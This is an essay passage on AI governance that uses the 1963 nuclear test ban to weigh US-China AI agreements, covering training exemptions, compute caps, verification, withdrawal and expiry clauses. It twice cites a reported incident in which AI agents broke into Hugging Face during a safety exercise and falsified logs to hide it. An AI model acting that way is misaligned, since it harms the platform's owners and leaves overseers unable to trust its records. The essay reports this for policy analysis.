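*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are one class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private organizations develop much of it, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

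Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because researchers can learn from a nuclear policy without copying it. They can borrow concepts to describe how rivals behave, or learn why an arrangement that worked for weapons would fail for AI. The test ban is most useful for the second purpose, because three of the differences change what its history implies for AI.

One difference is the speed of AI development. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and notes that a company has built a large data centre in around four months. On the modest version of the ceiling view, the 1963 treaty may have delayed further restraint by about thirteen years. In AI, even a two-year delay could span several generations of systems. But fast change also brings new accidents, so public concern may not go through a decade-long lull like the one after 1963.

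The second difference is that private companies now develop the leading AI systems, whereas in 1963 the American government owned the weapons laboratories and could promise what they would do. To control these companies, a government has to pass laws or strike bargains with them. Article I of the 1963 treaty required each party to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from conducting a forbidden test. An AI treaty could use the same wording, but each government would then need the power to enforce it at home.

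The third is detection, since training an AI system doesn't spread debris or shake the ground as nuclear tests can. The training runs on thousands of chips inside a building. A satellite can photograph the building and its power lines, but the photograph doesn't show what the chips are calculating. Other governments can examine the system itself only after the developer releases it.

### Training and internal use

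Kennedy's negotiators banned the tests that each side could detect for itself. Governments that followed the same reasoning today would probably ban the release of certain AI systems, or certain public uses of AI, and leave training and internal use unrestricted. A company could then train a much stronger system, use it for its own research and release it if the agreement lapsed.

An exemption for internal testing could be more dangerous than the one for underground tests, because underground tests usually kept the debris in the rock. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A ban on releasing dangerous systems would not have covered these agents,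 because OpenAI was testing them internally.

A cap on computing power would limit training, but Finke says it would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the systems. Suppose that researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After t years, a developer who obeys the cap can train a system that would have taken 2ᵗ times the cap when governments signed the treaty, which is 8 times after three years and 16 times after four. Research on algorithms would then be the counterpart of underground testing, a legal way to achieve much of what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

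The Shenzhen understanding restricts the least. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is still a human involved in the decision. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the meeting. As with underground tests, growth in an activity that an agreement leaves unrestricted does not show that the agreement caused the growth.

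### Which fear an agreement would remove

No single fear about AI compares with the fear of fallout. Finke lists systems that escape human control, military AI, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the risks governments might want to reduce. Each worries different people, and a narrow agreement would probably reassure only one of these groups.

An agreement on human control of nuclear weapons addresses perhaps the most vivid of these fears, a machine starting a war. It would require little of either government if neither intended to delegate that decision. So far there is no sign that it has calmed anyone. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of systems far more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development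 and a ban on superintelligence. Both were already worried, so their reactions are weak evidence about the public, and an unwritten understanding was never likely to calm many people.

If the earlier model of first steps is right, the risk is greater with an agreement that ends the most visible harm. Suppose AI agents keep breaking into hospitals and government websites, and the two governments respond with a treaty that forces companies to keep agents off the open internet during tests. The treaty might stop the break-ins, but then people who had worried about their medical records would have less reason to ask what the companies were training, and the campaign for limits on training could lose them as SANE lost its supporters. If the break-ins continued, the treaty would have failed at its aim, but the pressure for a deeper one would remain.

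### What supporters would have to promise

Kennedy got the Joint Chiefs' support by accepting the four safeguards. Bessent has presented the Shenzhen understanding to Americans in a similar way. He said in the same interview that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, and that keeping American laboratories at the frontier was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

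The US government also tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. There is no evidence that anyone demanded these rules in exchange for the understanding. The trade dispute over chips is much older, and officials would very likely have issued the rules anyway. A spoken understanding does not require a Senate vote, so Trump had little reason to make concessions to its opponents.

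A binding treaty, by contrast, would need 67 votes if every senator took part, and the companies, their investors and the armed forces could all ask for concessions, perhaps public money for data centres, quicker permits, or a promise that the government would never regulate internal research. Frudd reports that Trump has already said he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

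The history of the safeguards suggests that supporters should worry most about a promise with no end date. Fourteen years later, the military was still using Kennedy's promise of vigorous underground testing to argue against a comprehensive ban. A promise of five years of public money could do less damage, even if it cost more at first.

### Whether it would build verification

Research on verification began before the current talks. In an early study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined how governments check nuclear agreements and whether they could check rules on training AI with large numbers of specialized chips. Baker is cautiously hopeful. States have already disclosed the locations of their nuclear power plants and even their missile bases, which are at least as sensitive as data centres. By rough calculations, inspecting data centres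 would cost about as much as states accept for inspecting nuclear materials, or less.

This depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable on-chip mechanisms that let an inspector confirm how a company has used the chips without revealing its data or software. Baker argues that governments should also start with a limited system whose powers they can expand once they have the political will. All the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

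The test ban does not fit that sequence well. The three governments chose their partial ban because it needed no inspectors, and the later monitoring network came mostly from separate research and the Group of Scientific Experts. Baker's weaker systems covered less but usually had inspectors from the start. So if governments have to choose, a first AI agreement with inspections at a few declared data centres would probably do more for a later treaty than a broad promise that nobody checks.

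A weak inspection system is also dangerous because it can give false comfort. For years international inspectors looked mainly at the nuclear sites that governments declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection, and the shock led governments to strengthen the rules. Baker counts this as evidence that failures bring improvement, but the world was fortunate that the programme came to light before Iraq had a weapon.

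The US-China incident channel involves no inspection, but it could lead governments to build some of what verification needs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to do so. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. None of this would uncover an incident that a government wanted to hide. A company might not know what had happened either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their logs.

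Secrecy may be the hardest part, as it was for Khrushchev. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who recommended AI safety talks because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Eisenhower saw a similar benefit in sending inspectors to the Soviet Union, but said so only in private. Using this argument to win support for talks in Washington gives the Chinese a reason to disclose less. Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety, which Hatz summarizes, found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

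### States and firms outside the agreement

The Lima and Shenzhen statements involve two of the nine countries with nuclear weapons. A US-China agreement on the most advanced AI would cover a much larger share of its field. Trump said after Shenzhen that no other country was close to the leading two, and he is probably right for now.

A country outside the agreement could catch up faster in AI than in nuclear weapons. China exploded its first bomb only fourteen months after the test ban was signed, but its nuclear programme had been running since the 1950s. Finke considers an outside country that has been well behind and then obtains enough chips to train a system at the treaty's limit. It would then mainly need to build a data centre, which has taken as little as four months. He therefore recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice, so that it is free of the limit before the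 newcomer can overtake it. The 1963 treaty had a similar notice period of three months. But a party could also use the four months to prepare its own next training run.

Outsiders do not need to own the chips, because they can rent computing power from data centres abroad. The American rules of November restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in such centres. A company whose government had accepted a limit could also rent computing power in a third country to train its system. The 1963 treaty forbade parties to encourage or take part in anyone else's prohibited tests, and a limit on AI training would need a similar rule for rented computing.

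Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run a trained system. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the system after the developer's government joins a treaty. The treaty can stop future publication but cannot recover existing copies, a problem that had no equivalent in nuclear testing.

Countries outside the agreement may also object on principle. China complained in 1963 that the nuclear powers were consolidating a monopoly. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one nation's advantage the same way. China could see a cap on computing power this way if it were agreed while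 the United States was ahead, since the cap might preserve that lead.

### Momentum or false reassurance

Melanie Sisson, a security specialist at Brookings, told VOA in the autumn of 2026 that she expected no breakthrough at the November talks, but that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for future cooperation. George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides may want to begin with something relatively easy, because results build trust. He gave farm trade as an example of an easy subject and AI as an example of a contentious one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) stress the need for "a habit of talking" in the title of *Before the first AI crisis*, published as the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

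The argument that a first agreement is a stepping stone to later ones is most convincing when it rests on the practice officials gain. Officials who have used a channel for a false alarm will probably handle a real emergency better. The claim that easy agreements build trust for hard ones has weaker support because, as Downs and his colleagues argued, a government that keeps an easy promise has shown little about how it would treat a hard one.

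Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, defends limited steps on different grounds. He thinks the September results may already be near the most the United States and China can agree to, since China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a narrow agreement wouldn't take the place of a deep one, because no deep one is available. None was available in July 1963 either, but that doesn't settle whether a first step makes a later one harder.

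The best-known complaint that a limited measure asks too little came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades. In 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He also wrote that the pause would be better than none, so his objection is milder than the ceiling view.

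A model by Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, comes closer to that stronger claim. In their technology race, spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. An incident channel could have the same effect, because a government that expects to be able to explain an accident to its rival may accept a higher risk of one.

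One reply is that without the channel the accidents would still happen, and the rival might mistake one for a deliberate attack. This seems right for the present talks. The two governments hardly disclose enough to each other to make anyone take larger risks, and the talks have not removed any harm that people were protesting about. The worry about false reassurance applies more to a treaty with a signing ceremony, a visible success and an exemption for training. After 1963 the public relaxed before the fallout had gone, which suggests that an impressive announcement can reassure people even before anything has improved.

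### Dates, reviews, research and expiry

The obvious way to improve on an undated pledge like the one made in 1963 is to set a date. The US-China dialogue has dates, with sessions in September and November and a meeting of the two leaders expected in December. Scheduled meetings make officials prepare something to say, but they do not guarantee agreement. Negotiators met in Geneva for years without agreeing on a comprehensive ban.

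The AI dialogue also depends on the trade talks between Bessent and He, who run it as part of them. The trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. This arrangement puts two senior officials who have their leaders' confidence in charge of the AI talks, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop those talks too. In 1960 a dispute over a spy plane ended the best chance of a test ban in much the same way. A separate technical group might last longer. The seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts kept working through the early 1980s, when their governments were hardly negotiating about tests.

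Review conferences help if they can change an agreement. Those on the ozone agreement could do so by majority vote, but the 1991 conference on the 1963 treaty could not, because the United States had a veto. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let a majority of other states set limits on its AI, so reviews of a first AI agreement would have to rely on persuasion. They would also have to be more frequent than the ozone reviews, which could be four years apart. At the invented rate of progress used above, a cap left unchanged for four years would allow a sixteenfold gain.

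Funding verification research has a stronger record. Project VELA corrected the Air Force's estimate of Soviet earthquakes, and later research gave the negotiators of 1994 a working design for a monitoring network. The Americans would have benefited from correct figures in 1959, which is a reason to fund the research before talks become serious. Unlike a narrow treaty, the research makes a deeper agreement easier to reach without removing anyone's reason to want one. But governments may use unfinished research as an excuse to delay an agreement. The Reagan administration spent three years on verifying a limit that hardly constrained anyone, while it put off a comprehensive ban.

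An expiry date is the remedy with the clearest record of success. When the NPT's first term ended in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons had the leverage to get a deadline for the comprehensive ban. The 1963 treaty gave them no similar opportunity because its duration was unlimited. The expiry date worked because the nuclear powers badly wanted the extension and the Cold War was over. But a government that was indifferent to an AI agreement could let it lapse.

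Finke recommends a fixed term as well. The parties would set up an organization at the start of the term, and at the end it would specify the conditions for safely resuming development. Parties could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. None of the treaties in his survey specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had succeeded. But he also points out that under a fixed term, developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to exceed it, and companies know exactly when to lobby. This can go badly, as it did when the testing moratorium ended in 1961 and both superpowers then tested faster than they ever had.

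Finke starts with a strict limit and asks when governments can safely relax it. The makers of the 1963 treaty had nearly the reverse problem, because they started with a loose limit and hoped to tighten it. For a looser agreement like theirs, it might make more sense to put the expiry date on the exemption. Governments could ban certain releases permanently and allow unrestricted internal use for, say, two years, after which they would have to agree on rules for internal use or openly renew the permission. Any government that wanted to keep the exemption would then need the others' consent.

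The United States would have refused such a clause in 1963, because the Joint Chiefs had made continued underground testing a condition of their support. Washington and Beijing might well refuse it now. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent bases his case for the talks on the United States staying ahead. A weaker version would require each government to publish its reasons whenever it renewed the exemption. This would place little burden on the governments and give critics at home stated reasons to respond to.
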